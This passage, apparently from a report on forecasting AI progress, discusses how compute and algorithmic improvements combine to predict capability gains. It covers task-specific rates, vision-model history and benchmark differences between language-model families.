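| Rates for today's language models | 1.13 | 2 years |

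The three-year prediction had to be right, because the width was calculated from the same rates and the same three years. The check is still useful for showing how far off other assumptions would have been. Ignoring better algorithms would have doubled the predicted time, and using the language-model rates would have made it about a third too short.

A narrow skill needs its own algorithmic rate because discoveries that help with one task may do little for another. The rate can also change within a field. The same study attributes only 31 to 35 percent of the improvement from ResNet-50 to later vision models to algorithms, about half the share for the step from AlexNet. A forecaster who extrapolated the balance between compute and algorithms from the 2012 to 2015 crossing would have overestimated the role of algorithms in later years.

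Language models have general skills, but their progress differs between tasks. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on a programming benchmark, and worse at guessing where a photograph was taken, than expected from their overall capability. Several of Google's Gemini models did better than expected on the photograph task. Epoch AI now publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which give a forecaster a starting point for those fields. For other skills, the forecaster can measure the gain per OOM by testing a family of models with known compute on the task itself. The forecaster can then test the best model from each of the past few years to see how much faster capability rose than expected from compute alone.
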